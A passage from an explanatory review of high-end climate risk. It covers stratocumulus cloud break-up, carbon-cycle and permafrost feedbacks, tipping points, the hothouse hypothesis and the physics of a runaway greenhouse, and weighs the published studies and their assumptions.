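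The study's most obvious weakness is that it uses one patch, in permanent July sunlight with no day or night, to represent every deck on Earth. Singer (2024), in *The role of small-scale cloud, aerosol, and radiation processes for Earth's climate*, a thesis that Schneider supervised, reproduces the break-up with five simple equations. Raising the coefficient for heat and moisture exchange with the sea by 7% lowered the threshold from 1,900 to 750 ppm. A patch that starts colder also keeps its clouds longer, so real decks would shrink gradually towards the cold coastal water, and the regional average would change smoothly. The model does not independently confirm the lag in re-forming, because Singer tuned it to the 2019 simulations and weighted the tuning to preserve that lag.

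Salazar and Tziperman (2023), in *Exploring Subtropical Stratocumulus Multiple Equilibria Using a Mixed-Layer Model*, built a separate simple model at Harvard and also found that the clouds broke up and were slow to return, though they too tuned some parameters to the 2019 results. The size of the lag depended heavily on rainfall and on how readily dry air mixed in. In Singer's model, the clouds survived to 8,000 ppm of CO2 when the sea temperature and the strength of the lid above them were held fixed, whereas Salazar and Tziperman's clouds broke up even without the feedback between cloud cover and the sea. The experiments differ in detail, but they leave it unclear how much of the instability comes from CO2 acting directly on the clouds.

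The simulations by Chammas and colleagues are only partly relevant here, because the team fixed the sea temperatures, so thinning clouds could not warm the water. Global models have run at CO2 concentrations of up to 9,000 ppm without showing the instability. This is only weak evidence against it, because the models' formulas represent these clouds badly.

### How much warming a break-up would add

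The global figure of 8 °C comes from a short calculation. Stratocumulus decks cover about 6.5% of the Earth and reflect roughly 100 W/m² more sunlight than scattered cumulus would, so losing them would add about 6.5 W/m² averaged over the globe, more than the forcing from one and a half doublings of CO2. Schneider's team multiplied this by 1.2 °C per W/m², a value typical of the more sensitive models of the time and equivalent to 4.8 °C per doubling. With λ = −1.3 W/m² per °C, the same loss of cloud would cause 5.0 °C of warming.

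*Investigating the effects of a subtropical stratocumulus cloud breakup in warm climates* (Salazar, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) simulated a breakup in a full global model, CESM2. The study prescribed uniform stratocumulus over the subtropical oceans, then removed it completely, in both a pre-industrial and a high-CO2 climate. This warmed the globe by at most about 4.5 °C. Changes in low clouds elsewhere limited the warming, an effect the single-patch study could not have captured. The result is an approximate upper limit on the warming from a breakup in one model. The experiment did not test whether the decks would break up, or at what CO2 level.

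Supporters of the idea point to the early Eocene, when the Arctic was largely free of frost. Global models reproduce this only at CO2 levels above 4,000 ppm, at least about twice the reconstructed level, and a loss of stratocumulus clouds could supply the missing warmth. In CESM2, removing these clouds reduced the number of freezing days in the continental interiors but could not explain the Eocene climate on its own.

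### What a single value of S leaves out

S describes warming well at CO2 levels near a doubling, about 560 ppm, though curvature still adds about 0.1 °C if λ₀ is −1.3 and 0.6 °C if it is −0.8. At a quadrupling, about 1,120 ppm, it adds 0.5 °C and 3.3 °C respectively. The 0.5 °C is smaller than the uncertainty in S. Modellers who calculate S by halving the warming from a quadrupling have already included part of the curvature, so adding the full correction would count that part twice.

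No value of S includes the break-up of cloud decks. If it happens, it would most likely begin between 1,000 and 2,200 ppm of CO2-equivalent, and the best estimate of the added warming is closer to 4.5 °C than to 8 °C. The threshold is a total concentration in the air, so any carbon that warming releases from land and ocean would bring it closer.

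## Carbon release, tipping points and the hothouse hypothesis

Carbon-cycle feedback changes how much CO2 is in the air but not how sensitive the climate is to it. Suppose that burning a certain amount of fossil fuel would raise CO2 from 280 to 560 ppm if forests and oceans kept absorbing their present share. With an ECS of 3 °C, the planet would eventually warm by 3 °C. If warming weakened that absorption and CO2 reached 640 ppm instead, the same fuel would eventually cause 3.6 °C of warming at the same ECS.

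The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon emitted as CO2 (about 3,700 billion tonnes of CO2) causes 1.65 °C of warming, with a likely range of 1.0 to 2.3 °C. At that ratio, 100 billion tonnes of carbon, or nine to ten years of emissions at the present rate, add about 0.17 °C. Each added tonne of CO2 traps slightly less heat than the last, but the land and ocean absorb a smaller share as total emissions grow, so the ratio stays nearly constant. It already includes some carbon-cycle feedback, because these sinks weaken with warming in the models used to estimate it. Most of those models leave out permafrost and wetland methane, which would add further warming.

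### Where the carbon would come from

The land and ocean now absorb more than half of the CO2 that people emit. Much of the feedback is a reduction in this absorption, and only part of it is the release of carbon from old stores. The values in the table are from the IPCC's 2021 assessment and the models it drew on.

| Process | Effect of each degree of warming | Speed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
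| Soils and forests | Land holds about 45 billion tonnes less carbon (±50) | Decades to centuries | Low on the amount |
| Ocean sink | Ocean holds about 17 billion tonnes less (±5) | Decades to centuries | Fairly high |
| Permafrost | About 18 billion tonnes released as CO2 by 2100 (3 to 41) | Decades to millennia | High that it happens, low on the amount |
| Wetland methane | About 0.03 W/m² of extra forcing | Years | Moderate |
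| Seabed methane | Very unlikely to be detectable this century | Centuries to millennia | Low for the distant future |

**Soils.** Plants take carbon from the air, and microbes return it when they decompose dead matter. Extra CO2 speeds up plant growth and warmth speeds up decomposition, so the land gains or loses carbon depending on which effect is stronger. *Interplay between climate and carbon cycle feedbacks could substantially enhance future warming* (Kaufhold, 2025) simulated both effects to the year 3000 with CLIMBER-X, a fast, coarse-grained model of the climate and carbon cycle. In a scenario with intermediate emissions, the land ended up with 150 billion tonnes more carbon than before industrialisation if climate sensitivity was 2 °C, and 380 billion tonnes less if it was 5 °C. Most of the difference was in the soil.

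**Permafrost.** Frozen ground in the far north holds about 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon, the remains of plants that froze before they could rot. Once the ground thaws, microbes turn the carbon into CO2 where the soil is dry and partly into methane where it is waterlogged. In Kaufhold's simulations, permafrost lost 30 to 60% of its area at a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, depending on emissions, and 61 to 94% at 5 °C. Permafrost may thaw faster than in these simulations, because coarse models mostly represent a slow thaw from the top down and miss places where melting ice makes the ground collapse.

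**Wetland methane.** Microbes in waterlogged soil produce more methane as the soil warms. In Kaufhold's simulations, most of the increase came from the tropics, with a smaller contribution from the far north. Methane can add to warming quickly, but it breaks down in the air within about a decade. Its concentration therefore depends on how fast wetlands are currently emitting it, and it cannot accumulate for centuries as CO2 does.

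**Forests and fire.** Heat and drought kill trees and feed fires, which return carbon to the air within hours. *We Are in the Anthropocene* (Rockström, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 drought and fire cut the land's carbon uptake to its lowest level since 2015, but that it is not yet clear whether this marks a lasting decline. Regrowing trees take carbon back up over decades, so fires cause a lasting rise in atmospheric CO2 only if they become more frequent or the forest does not grow back.

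Warm seawater holds less dissolved CO2 than cold seawater, and a warm surface layer mixes less with the deep ocean, so carbon moves down more slowly. But more CO2 in the air also pushes more into the water. The two effects nearly cancelled in Kaufhold's simulations, and the ocean kept absorbing carbon in every run.

**Seabed methane.** Cold and pressure trap methane in ice-like solids, called hydrates, under the sea floor. Hydrates matter more for the next ten thousand years than for the next hundred, because heat takes centuries to penetrate the sediment and microbes in the water convert much of the escaping gas to CO2 before it reaches the air. Kaufhold did not include hydrates.

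### How much release several degrees would need

At the IPCC's central ratio of warming to carbon emitted, another degree of warming would take about 600 billion tonnes of carbon, and another three degrees would take 1,800 billion. The latter is more than all the carbon in permafrost and over three times the roughly 500 billion tonnes emitted to date, according to Kaufhold. At the top of the ratio's likely range, three degrees would still take 1,300 billion tonnes.

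Warming would sustain itself if each degree released enough carbon to cause the next, which would also take roughly 600 billion tonnes. The energy equation gives a similar figure. With λ = −1.3, each degree would have to raise atmospheric CO2 by about a quarter. At today's level of about 430 ppm, that means 230 billion tonnes of carbon staying in the air. Less than half of emitted carbon stays there, so the release would have to be around 500 billion tonnes.

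By 2100, permafrost would release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon per degree of warming, about 3% of what self-sustaining warming requires, or 7% at the top of the estimated range. The share is larger in Kaufhold's thousand-year simulations. Between the runs with climate sensitivities of 2 and 5 °C, land carbon differed by 530 billion tonnes and the temperature in the year 3000 by 3.8 °C, or about 140 billion tonnes per degree. This is a quarter of the requirement and would amplify warming by around 30%. The effect of warming alone is somewhat larger, because the hotter run also had more CO2 in the air, which increased plant growth and offset some of the carbon loss.

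### Simulations to the year 3000

Carbon-cycle feedback adds the most warming when climate sensitivity is high. In the middle scenario, Kaufhold's team found that raising the sensitivity by two thirds, from 3 °C to 5 °C, roughly doubled peak warming, from 3.5 °C to 7.2 °C. They then repeated the high-sensitivity run with the CO2 and methane levels from the run with a sensitivity of 3 °C. By the year 3000, the higher sensitivity alone had added 1.3 °C, and the extra CO2 and methane had added another 1.3 °C.

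These peaks are probably too high, or at least too early. Kaufhold's team represented a sensitivity of 5 °C by multiplying the greenhouse forcing by five thirds without changing the model's feedbacks. In reality, a high sensitivity would mean that the planet loses little extra heat to space per degree of warming, and much of the warming would be delayed until the deep ocean warmed. With the ocean heat uptake implied by a TCR of 1.8 °C, a true ECS of 5 °C gives a TCR of about 2.3 °C, while multiplying the forcing gives about 3 °C. Kaufhold reports that the method reproduces the warming of global models with different sensitivities, so the error may be modest. The error matters much less over a thousand years.

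Rockström and colleagues used the same model for three cases. In the first, people cut emissions very fast and then remove CO2 from the air. The other two follow the middling scenario, in which emissions peak at 12 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2040, fall to 2.6 billion by 2100 and reach zero by 2250. Each case has three versions: one with a standard carbon cycle, one in which methane lasts longer in a warmer climate, and one in which methane lasts longer and further CO2 no longer speeds up plant growth.

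| | Fast cuts, ECS 3 °C | Middling emissions, ECS 3 °C | Middling emissions, ECS 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak warming | Well below 2 °C | Up to 4 °C | 4.5 to nearly 6 °C |
| Warming in the year 3000 | About 1 °C | About 3 °C | 4 to 4.5 °C |

In the last column, the results vary by more than a degree with the carbon assumptions alone. That column uses an ECS of 4 °C, which is at the top of the IPCC's likely range and near the 95th percentile of the 2026 update by Cooper and colleagues, so it represents an unlikely but plausible case.

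In all three cases, temperature fell after emissions stopped, but very slowly. Most of the decline depends on the ocean absorbing CO2, and part of the CO2 stays in the air for tens of thousands of years. A planet can therefore remain hot for millennia without having a second stable climate.

Rockström and colleagues also repeated the mid-range runs with permanent emissions of 0.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, about 5% of the present rate. These emissions held the temperature near its peak for at least a thousand years. Farming and industry could easily emit that much, and so could thawing soils, which is why the researchers worry that a natural release might cancel out human efforts to cool the planet. But holding the temperature at 4 °C takes far less carbon than raising it. Over a thousand years, 0.5 billion tonnes a year adds up to 500 billion tonnes, about as much as it would take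 to warm the planet by one more degree.

### The hothouse hypothesis

Steffen, Rockström and colleagues (2018), in *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene*, proposed that beyond a certain threshold, the planet's own feedbacks would carry it to a much hotter climate even as people cut emissions. They suggested that the threshold could be as low as 2 °C of warming, and that the resulting "Hothouse Earth" would be some 4 to 5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. In their account, some ice sheets, forests and frozen soils would begin to fail at 2 °C. This would add warming, which would push other parts of the system past their own limits and cause still more warming.

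The paper was a review and an argument, with no new simulations. For a world at 2 °C, Steffen and colleagues added up the effects of thawing permafrost, weaker land and ocean sinks, dying forests and faster decomposition in the sea, and got about 0.5 °C of extra warming by 2100. This is about a quarter of a degree for each degree of warming, close to the share in Kaufhold's simulations and far short of self-sustaining. The hypothesis therefore depends on what happens after 2100, on tipping points triggering one another, and on feedbacks that the sum leaves out.

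Rockström, a co-author of the 2018 paper, now states the case cautiously. Rockström and colleagues (2026) find no solid evidence that feedbacks ever pushed a warm Earth into a hot state and remained the main driver of its climate for long without continued outside forcing. They consider it unlikely that the planet has already passed a point of no return, and note that the land and ocean still absorb carbon and that climate sensitivity shows no clear sign of rising. However, they cannot rule out that feedbacks could push warming above 5 or 6 °C or keep it there. This is a much weaker claim than saying that a threshold lies near 2 °C.

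### Tipping thresholds and the warming they would add

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimates of individual thresholds. The researchers reviewed hundreds of studies and identified 16 parts of the climate system in which change becomes self-perpetuating beyond some level of warming (Tandon, 2022, *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger ‘multiple’ tipping points*). The table lists the nine that matter for the whole planet.

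| Part of the climate system | Threshold, central (range) | Time to play out | Effect on global temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years | +0.13 °C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1–3) | 2,000 years | +0.05 °C |
| Sinking of cold water in the Labrador Sea | 1.8 °C (1.1–3.8) | 10 years | −0.5 °C |
| Low-lying basins of East Antarctica | 3 °C (2–6) | 2,000 years | +0.05 °C |
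| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2–6) | 100 years | +0.1 to 0.2 °C |
| Sudden collapse of northern permafrost | 4 °C (3–6) | 50 years | +0.2 to 0.4 °C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 °C (1.4–8) | 50 years | −0.5 °C |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3 °C (4.5–8.7) | 20 years | +0.6 °C |
| Rest of the East Antarctic ice sheet | 7.5 °C (5–10) | 10,000 years or more | +0.6 °C |

Present warming of about 1.4 °C is already within the threshold range of four of the tipping elements in the table. Tipping several of them would be disastrous for sea level, rainfall and the people who live nearby, but the effect on global temperature would be small. If every element with a central threshold of 4 °C or less tipped, those that warm the planet would add about 0.8 °C at most, and a quarter of that would take thousands of years. The failure of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents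 that carries warm water north, would cool the planet by half a degree, mainly around the North Atlantic. Even if every warming element in the table tipped, the total would be about 2 °C, and the last part of that would require the planet to be 7.5 °C warmer already.

One tipping event can make another more likely, for instance when meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic currents. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (2026) describes three patterns. In a domino cascade, the first part of the climate system to tip causes the second to tip with no further forcing. In a two-phase cascade, the second moves closer to its threshold but needs more warming to cross it. In a joint cascade, both tip at almost the same time. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024) estimates the risk using a simplified model of four linked parts. If current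 policies continue this century, the estimated chance of tipping by 2300 is 45%, with a range of 23 to 71%, even if temperatures later return below 1.5 °C.

Such cascades change how likely each event is and when it happens, but not how much warming it adds, so the total of about 2 °C still applies to a full cascade. That total limits the hothouse hypothesis more than any argument about the thresholds, which are very uncertain.

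The limit has two weak points. The estimates cover only direct effects, such as darker ground or released carbon, but a tipping event could also change λ. Losing the West Antarctic ice sheet, for example, could bring back the stronger feedbacks of the Pliocene and add far more than 0.05 °C. The list may also be incomplete. It omits the break-up of stratocumulus decks, which could add more warming than everything else combined, although only at very high CO2. Climate models can't be relied on to reveal what is missing, because they have particular trouble with tipping points (Eos, *Earth's climate may go from greenhouse to hothouse*).

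### A model with a second stable climate

For years the hothouse hypothesis lacked a specific mechanism for a sudden jump to a hotter stable climate. Chavez, Rombouts and Ghil (2026), in *A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism*, offer one. Their model treats the whole Earth as a single point with one temperature, one stock of carbon in the air, another in the upper ocean, and one number for the condition of the world's vegetation. The temperature T, in kelvin, follows

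c dT/dt = 342.5 × (1 − albedo) − 1.74 × (T − 154) + 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

where c is the heat capacity, C is the carbon in the air and C₀ its pre-industrial value. The albedo is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects. The first term on the right is absorbed sunlight, the second is heat lost to space and the third is the forcing from CO2.

Two processes produce the jump. The first is the growth of algae on melting ice. Their dark pigments make the ice absorb more sunlight and melt faster, which gives the algae more wet surface to live on. In the model, this self-reinforcing spread begins at a global average temperature of 290 K, about 3.5 °C above pre-industrial, and is complete at 294 K. Land albedo falls from 0.40 to 0.35 over that range. The second process is the death of plants that cannot tolerate heat, which reduces how much carbon the land absorbs.

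Chavez and colleagues then held emissions at a constant rate and looked for temperatures at which the model would settle. With no emissions, it has one stable climate, the pre-industrial one at 13.4 °C. At 21 billion tonnes of carbon a year, it has two stable states, one a warmed version of the present climate and the other at 22.7 °C with CO2 at 617 ppm.

| Constant emissions (billion tonnes of carbon a year) | Vegetation intact | Vegetation 30% degraded |
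|---|---|---|
| Present type of climate disappears above | 31.5 | 21.5 |
| Hothouse disappears below | 16.5 | 16.5 |

Emissions were about 11.6 billion tonnes in 2022, below every value in the table. When Chavez and colleagues ran the model with changing emissions, it stayed close to ordinary climate models in three of the four scenarios and tipped only in the highest, RCP 8.5. In that run, the present type of climate ceased to exist in 2055, after 1,235 billion tonnes of cumulative emissions. The temperature diverged from ordinary models around 2085 and eventually reached 26.5 °C, about 13 °C above pre-industrial. RCP 8.5 belongs to an old set of scenarios that modellers have replaced more than once, most recently with the seven in Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026).

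If vegetation is held fixed, as it is in the table, the hothouse would end once emissions fell below 16.5 billion tonnes, a rate well above today's, and the planet could soon return to a cooler climate. But in a hothouse the model's vegetation would go on degrading until the land became a source of carbon. Chavez and colleagues therefore expect that a return would require people to remove carbon from the air on a large scale.

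### Testing a model with no geography

The model matches the temperature record since 1880 better than most of 42 global climate models. This match provides little evidence about the hothouse hypothesis, because ice in the model does not begin to darken until 290 K, and the world has not been that warm since measurements began.

A better test is to calculate the model's feedbacks from its published values. Heat lost to space contributes −1.74 W/m² per °C, and the steady decline in ocean albedo as the planet warms contributes +0.76, for a total of −0.98. These two feedbacks alone would give an ECS of 3.8 °C, which is high but reasonable. Between 290 and 294 K, the darkening ice adds another 1.1, making the total feedback, λ, slightly positive at about +0.1. The model's soils and ocean also release carbon as they warm, which adds roughly 0.4 more. Warming then no longer increases the planet's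 net heat loss, so the temperature climbs until the ice can get no darker.

The result therefore depends on the feedback estimate of 1.1, which is more than three times Sherwood and colleagues' estimate for all the world's snow and ice. Chavez and colleagues obtained it by resetting the albedo of ice-covered and snow-covered land to 0.3, the value for ice completely covered by algae, in a simulation of the late 21st century under RCP 8.5. This treats seasonal snow like a glacier in late summer, so the estimate is close to an upper limit, although they left out sea ice, which algae could also darken.

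Clouds are a further problem. Chavez and colleagues allowed for them by adding the same amount, about 0.17, to the land albedo before and after the darkening, so the full change at the surface alters how much sunlight the planet reflects to space. In reality, sunlight crosses the atmosphere twice, and clouds and air hide roughly half of such a change or more. Halving the 1.1 brings the total feedback, carbon included, to about zero, and the second stable climate all but vanishes. Chavez and colleagues' own tests also found the result sensitive to land albedo. They varied 39 parameters one at a time, mostly by 20%, and the two stable climates survived changes to all of them except the upper and lower limits of land albedo.

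The model's treatment of plants shows the effect of its lack of geography more directly. It applies one set of temperature limits to all the vegetation on Earth. As heat kills the plants that prefer cool conditions, the limits shift towards those of tropical grasses, which in the model cannot grow unless the *global average* is above 289 K, or about 16 °C. The published values imply that, if warming stayed above about 2.8 °C, this shift would eventually be complete, and plant growth at that temperature would fall to a few per cent of its potential. But the real tropics are already far hotter than the global average, and those grasses thrive there. The model loses plants in places that are too hot for them without gaining any in places that suit them, so it exaggerates the loss of the land sink.

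Chavez and colleagues point out that a region can pass its own threshold while the global average looks safe, and that detailed models do not yet include the algae. Simple models have been right before. Energy-balance models of the 1970s had a stable "snowball Earth" state. According to *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change*, much of the climate community was incredulous about this "deep freeze" because it seemed to conflict with the geological evidence of the time. Geologists later found signs that the Earth had frozen over more than 600 million years ago.

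However, the snowball had a strong, well-understood feedback behind it, since fresh ice reflects several times as much sunlight as open sea and could cover the entire ocean. The hothouse has to rely on whatever ice remains on an already warm planet. Chavez and colleagues themselves cite a run of a detailed model, CESM2, that warmed smoothly into a hothouse at 16 times the present CO2, although the same model jumped abruptly into a snowball.

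Moinat, Marshall and Brunetti (2026), in *Competing climates of the present-day Earth*, ran a model with real continents, ocean currents, ice sheets and vegetation for thousands of years from different initial conditions. They found four stable climates at the same pre-industrial CO2 level of 280 ppm. One was a snowball, one had open water only near the equator, and one resembled the actual pre-industrial climate. The fourth, which they call "Hot", was about 3 °C warmer than the pre-industrial one.

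In the Hot climate the Atlantic overturning circulation had stopped. Heat that today crosses the equator to the north stayed in the southern hemisphere, where it melted about 95% of the sea ice around Antarctica, and the darker ocean absorbed more sunlight. Arctic sea ice grew by about a third. Armstrong McKay and colleagues instead give 0.5 °C of cooling for the same event. A likely reason for the difference is that the model starts with too much Antarctic sea ice and so can lose too much, which means its 3 °C of warming is probably an overestimate.

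Even so, this is the most realistic of these models to have a second warm climate, and its mechanism involves neither algae nor a release of carbon. Its warming is less than a third of the 10 °C that Chavez and colleagues propose.

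## Whether carbon dioxide could cause a true runaway greenhouse

None of the warm climates in the previous section comes close to evaporating the oceans, as a runaway greenhouse would. In a true runaway, outgoing heat stops rising as the surface warms. In ordinary water-vapour feedback, warming adds vapour and vapour adds warming, but λ stays negative, so the warming stops. Climate models showed this as early as 1967. In *The Runaway Greenhouse*, Goldblatt and Watson (2012) call it a common misconception that a runaway is this ordinary feedback continuing until the oceans boil.

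### Why emission has a ceiling

In hot, wet air, water vapour blocks the wavelengths of 8 to 12 micrometres at which much of the Earth's heat now escapes to space. Heat then escapes only from a layer high in the troposphere, above which the vapour is thin enough to let it through.

The temperature of the emitting layer hardly depends on the surface temperature. The layer forms where a certain mass of vapour lies overhead, and in saturated air the local temperature determines that mass, so the layer always has about the same temperature. Heating the surface evaporates more water, which in effect adds gas to the bottom of the atmosphere and leaves the upper part unchanged. Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, calculated that the emitting layer stays between 250 and 300 K for surface temperatures up to about 1,600 K. Emission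 levels off at 282 W/m², the same as a blackbody at about −8 °C.

A planet that absorbs more sunlight than this keeps heating. As the sea evaporated, the added vapour would raise the air pressure and therefore the boiling point, which would keep the sea from boiling. Some liquid would remain until the surface reached 374 °C, where liquid and vapour stop being distinct. The heating would end at over 1,100 °C, when the planet would be hot enough to radiate through another gap in water vapour's absorption, at around 4 micrometres.

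The ceiling is exact only for an atmosphere of pure steam. The Earth's air is mostly nitrogen and oxygen, which keep the upper air drier at a given surface temperature, so heat escapes from a lower and warmer level. As a planet with this kind of air warms, its emission rises above the ceiling to a peak, then falls back towards 282 W/m² as steam comes to make up most of the atmosphere. The runaway begins when absorbed sunlight exceeds the peak. Early theorists also derived a separate limit of around 385 W/m² for the stratosphere, but Goldblatt and Watson consider it effectively impossible to reach on Earth.

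### The ceiling and the sunlight

The Earth now absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight, well below any calculated limit on the thermal radiation a steam atmosphere can emit to space. But a steam atmosphere would absorb a different amount of sunlight, and the 2013 calculation revised the estimate of that amount far more than it revised the limit.

| Calculation | Ceiling on emission (W/m²) | Sunlight absorbed by a cloudless steam atmosphere (W/m²) |
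|---|---|---|
| James Kasting, 1988 | 310 | 222 |
| Goldblatt and colleagues, 2013 | 282 | 294 |

According to the 1988 calculation, a steam atmosphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun would lose more heat than it gained, cool, and rain out, but according to the 2013 calculation it would gain more heat than it lost and stay hot. The newer calculation used a much fuller list of the wavelengths at which water absorbs. It also corrected the 1988 assumption, made for lack of data, that steam scatters sunlight as much as air does. Steam scatters less, so more sunlight is absorbed.

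Absorbed sunlight exceeds the ceiling on emitted heat by only 12 W/m², and the excess depends on how the ceiling is calculated. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites two other calculations, 293 and 276 W/m², which would leave an excess of 1 or 18 W/m² with the same 294 W/m² of sunlight. Goldblatt and colleagues call their sunlight figure provisional because nobody has measured part of water vapour's absorption at visible wavelengths. All these figures leave out clouds, which can reduce both the sunlight absorbed and the heat emitted.

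If the 2013 figures are right, the Earth could have either a temperate climate or a steam atmosphere under the present Sun. This does not establish whether CO2 could push the planet from the first to the second.

### Hansen's "dead certainty"

In *Storms of My Grandchildren* (2009), James Hansen wrote that burning all reserves of oil, gas and coal would create "a substantial chance" of a runaway greenhouse. He believed that burning the tar sands and tar shale too would make it "a dead certainty".

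Goldblatt and Watson argued from energy balance. Extra CO2 raises the surface temperature at which the planet emits as much heat as it absorbs in sunlight, but it does not change how much heat the planet has to emit. As long as absorbed sunlight stays below the ceiling on emitted heat, the planet can balance the two at some temperature, however much CO2 is in the air. Kasting's calculations in the 1980s had found no runaway even with 100 bars of CO2, about a hundred times the pressure of the present atmosphere. Goldblatt and Watson concluded that adding CO2 is unlikely to cause a full runaway, even in principle.

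The weak point of this argument is that warming can make the planet darker, so that it absorbs more sunlight. The share of sunlight that the Earth reflects would have to fall from 30% to 16% for absorbed sunlight to reach a ceiling of 285 W/m², an increase of 45 W/m². Removing every low cloud would add about 25 W/m², and replacing all land with darker ocean would add another 5. That leaves a gap of 15 W/m², although extra vapour would also absorb some sunlight. Goldblatt and Watson therefore could not exclude a runaway completely, and added that nobody knew how humidity or high clouds would behave in very hot air. They thought the real danger behind Hansen's warning was a moist greenhouse, which enough warming could cause without absorbed sunlight reaching the ceiling.

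Hansen soon gave up the stronger claim. In *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2*, he and three colleagues concluded from a simplified three-dimensional model that no plausible human-made forcing could cause a runaway that evaporates the oceans. In their model, a forcing of 12 to 16 W/m², equivalent to 8 to 16 times as much CO2, would warm the planet by 16 to 24 °C. Water vapour would then make up about 1% of the atmosphere's mass, and the planet would lose hydrogen, and therefore water, to space faster than now. But rock weathering would remove the added CO2 within 10,000 to 100,000 years, long before the ocean had shrunk noticeably. Earth would reach a Venus-like state only if the Sun were a few tens of per cent brighter, which is a few billion years away.

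### The 30,000 ppm calculation

A year after the energy-balance argument, Goldblatt and colleagues found an exception to it. They modelled the atmosphere as a single column of air with the Earth's present nitrogen and various amounts of greenhouse gas. With saturated, cloudless air and the Earth's actual surface reflectivity of 12%, even pre-industrial levels of greenhouse gases produced a runaway. Since no runaway has happened, they inferred that the planet is now protected because much of its air is dry and its clouds reflect more heat than they trap.

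They represented this protection by lowering the humidity and by raising the surface reflectivity to 25% as a stand-in for low cloud. The planet then had a stable temperate climate with a safety margin. This margin is the largest amount by which emission could exceed absorbed sunlight as the surface warmed.

| Scenario | CO2 (ppm) | Methane (ppm) | Safety margin (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 287 | 0.8 | 24 |
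| Very high emissions, year 2100 | 936 | 3.75 | 18 |
| Rapid burning of the large fossil reserves | 3,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Arbitrarily high | 30,000 | 10 | None |

The calculation shows only that the margin disappears somewhere between 3,000 and 30,000 ppm, although the result is often summarised as a runaway at 30,000 ppm. If the margin kept shrinking at the rate between the second and third rows, it would be gone at about 8,000 ppm.

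There is not enough fossil fuel to reach 30,000 ppm. That concentration would put about 64,000 billion tonnes of carbon in the air, while Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 15,000 billion tonnes for all recoverable reserves and resources. If all of it were burned and between a third and two thirds of the carbon stayed in the air, the concentration would rise by roughly 2,400 to 4,700 ppm. The third row of the table is therefore physically possible, although current emissions scenarios stay far below it.

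Ramirez, Kopparapu and colleagues (2014), in *Can increased atmospheric CO₂ levels trigger a runaway greenhouse?*, repeated the calculation with similar absorption data but a different method. They found that the older result, no runaway at any level of CO₂, was probably still valid. Under the most pessimistic assumptions they could make, their model came close to a runaway at about 12 times the pre-industrial level (roughly 3,400 ppm). They judged that fossil fuels could raise CO₂ tenfold at most. That margin is small, so the result is reassuring mainly because the assumptions were extreme. Both studies also modelled the atmosphere as a single column, so they had to assume how humidity and clouds would behave. Ramirez and colleagues said that three-dimensional models would be needed to settle the question.

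### Dry air as a radiator

Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) had already published a three-dimensional study, *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*. They adapted a global climate model to air in which water vapour can become a main ingredient, kept the Earth's continents, held CO2 at 376 ppm and raised the sunlight step by step. The climate stayed stable until incoming sunlight, averaged over the globe, passed 375 W/m², compared with about 341 today. This figure measures the sunlight that arrives, before clouds and ground reflect part of it, though it is sometimes mistaken for a new ceiling on thermal emission. The ceiling for saturated air in their model was still 282 W/m².

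The planet withstood so much sunlight because of its dry regions. Air rises in the tropics, loses its moisture as rain, and sinks over the subtropics, where it warms and becomes drier still. Heat escapes easily through this dry air, so the subtropics can emit more than 282 W/m² and help cool the whole planet. In the simulations these regions grew and became drier as the sunlight increased. A single-column model could match the results only if its relative humidity was about 60% for the present climate and 45% near the runaway.

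Clouds had the opposite effect, because as the planet warmed, low clouds disappeared and the rest formed higher up, where they trapped more heat. When Leconte and colleagues removed the feedbacks from clouds and ice, the runaway did not begin until about 400 W/m², so those feedbacks made the planet less stable. They still found this effect when they varied the treatment of cloud droplets, although its size changed.

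Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, used a later version of the same model and followed the climate past the threshold. With 376 ppm of CO2, the runaway again began when incoming sunlight reached 375 W/m². Without CO2, it began at 400 W/m², with or without continents. CO2 therefore lowers the threshold, but the next few hundred ppm would matter much less than the first few hundred, because each doubling adds about the same forcing. Once the surface was hotter than about 340 K (67 °C), thermal emission to space was almost the same with and without CO2.

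Once the threshold was passed, thick cloud spread through the upper atmosphere and raised the share of sunlight the planet reflected from 20% to 45%. The cloud also trapped heat, so the planet still gained about 12 W/m². At that rate, evaporating the whole ocean would take about 20,000 years. Chaverot and colleagues could not simulate the full evaporation, so they removed the ocean from the model once 10 to 15 metres had evaporated. The surface then heated by about 400 °C within a few decades.

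They also tried to reverse the process. Starting from a surface at 96 °C in a run without CO2, they reduced the incoming sunlight from 400 W/m². At 375 the planet kept heating, but at 350, which is still more than it receives today, it cooled and returned to a temperate climate. Clouds are probably the reason. With 45% of today's sunlight reflected, the planet would absorb about 190 W/m², less than the roughly 210 it was emitting. This counts against the stable steam climate that Goldblatt and colleagues found for the present Sun, because their calculation had no clouds. But the evidence is limited, because only a small part of the simulated ocean had evaporated and the model ocean did not transport heat.

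Estimates of when the brightening Sun will cause a runaway greenhouse vary widely between models. The Sun brightens by about 1% every 110 million years. According to *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026), the threshold found by Leconte and colleagues implies a runaway in about 1.1 billion years, while another three-dimensional model remained stable at 1.21 times today's sunlight, a level the Sun will not reach for about 2.2 billion years.

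### A jump caused by CO2

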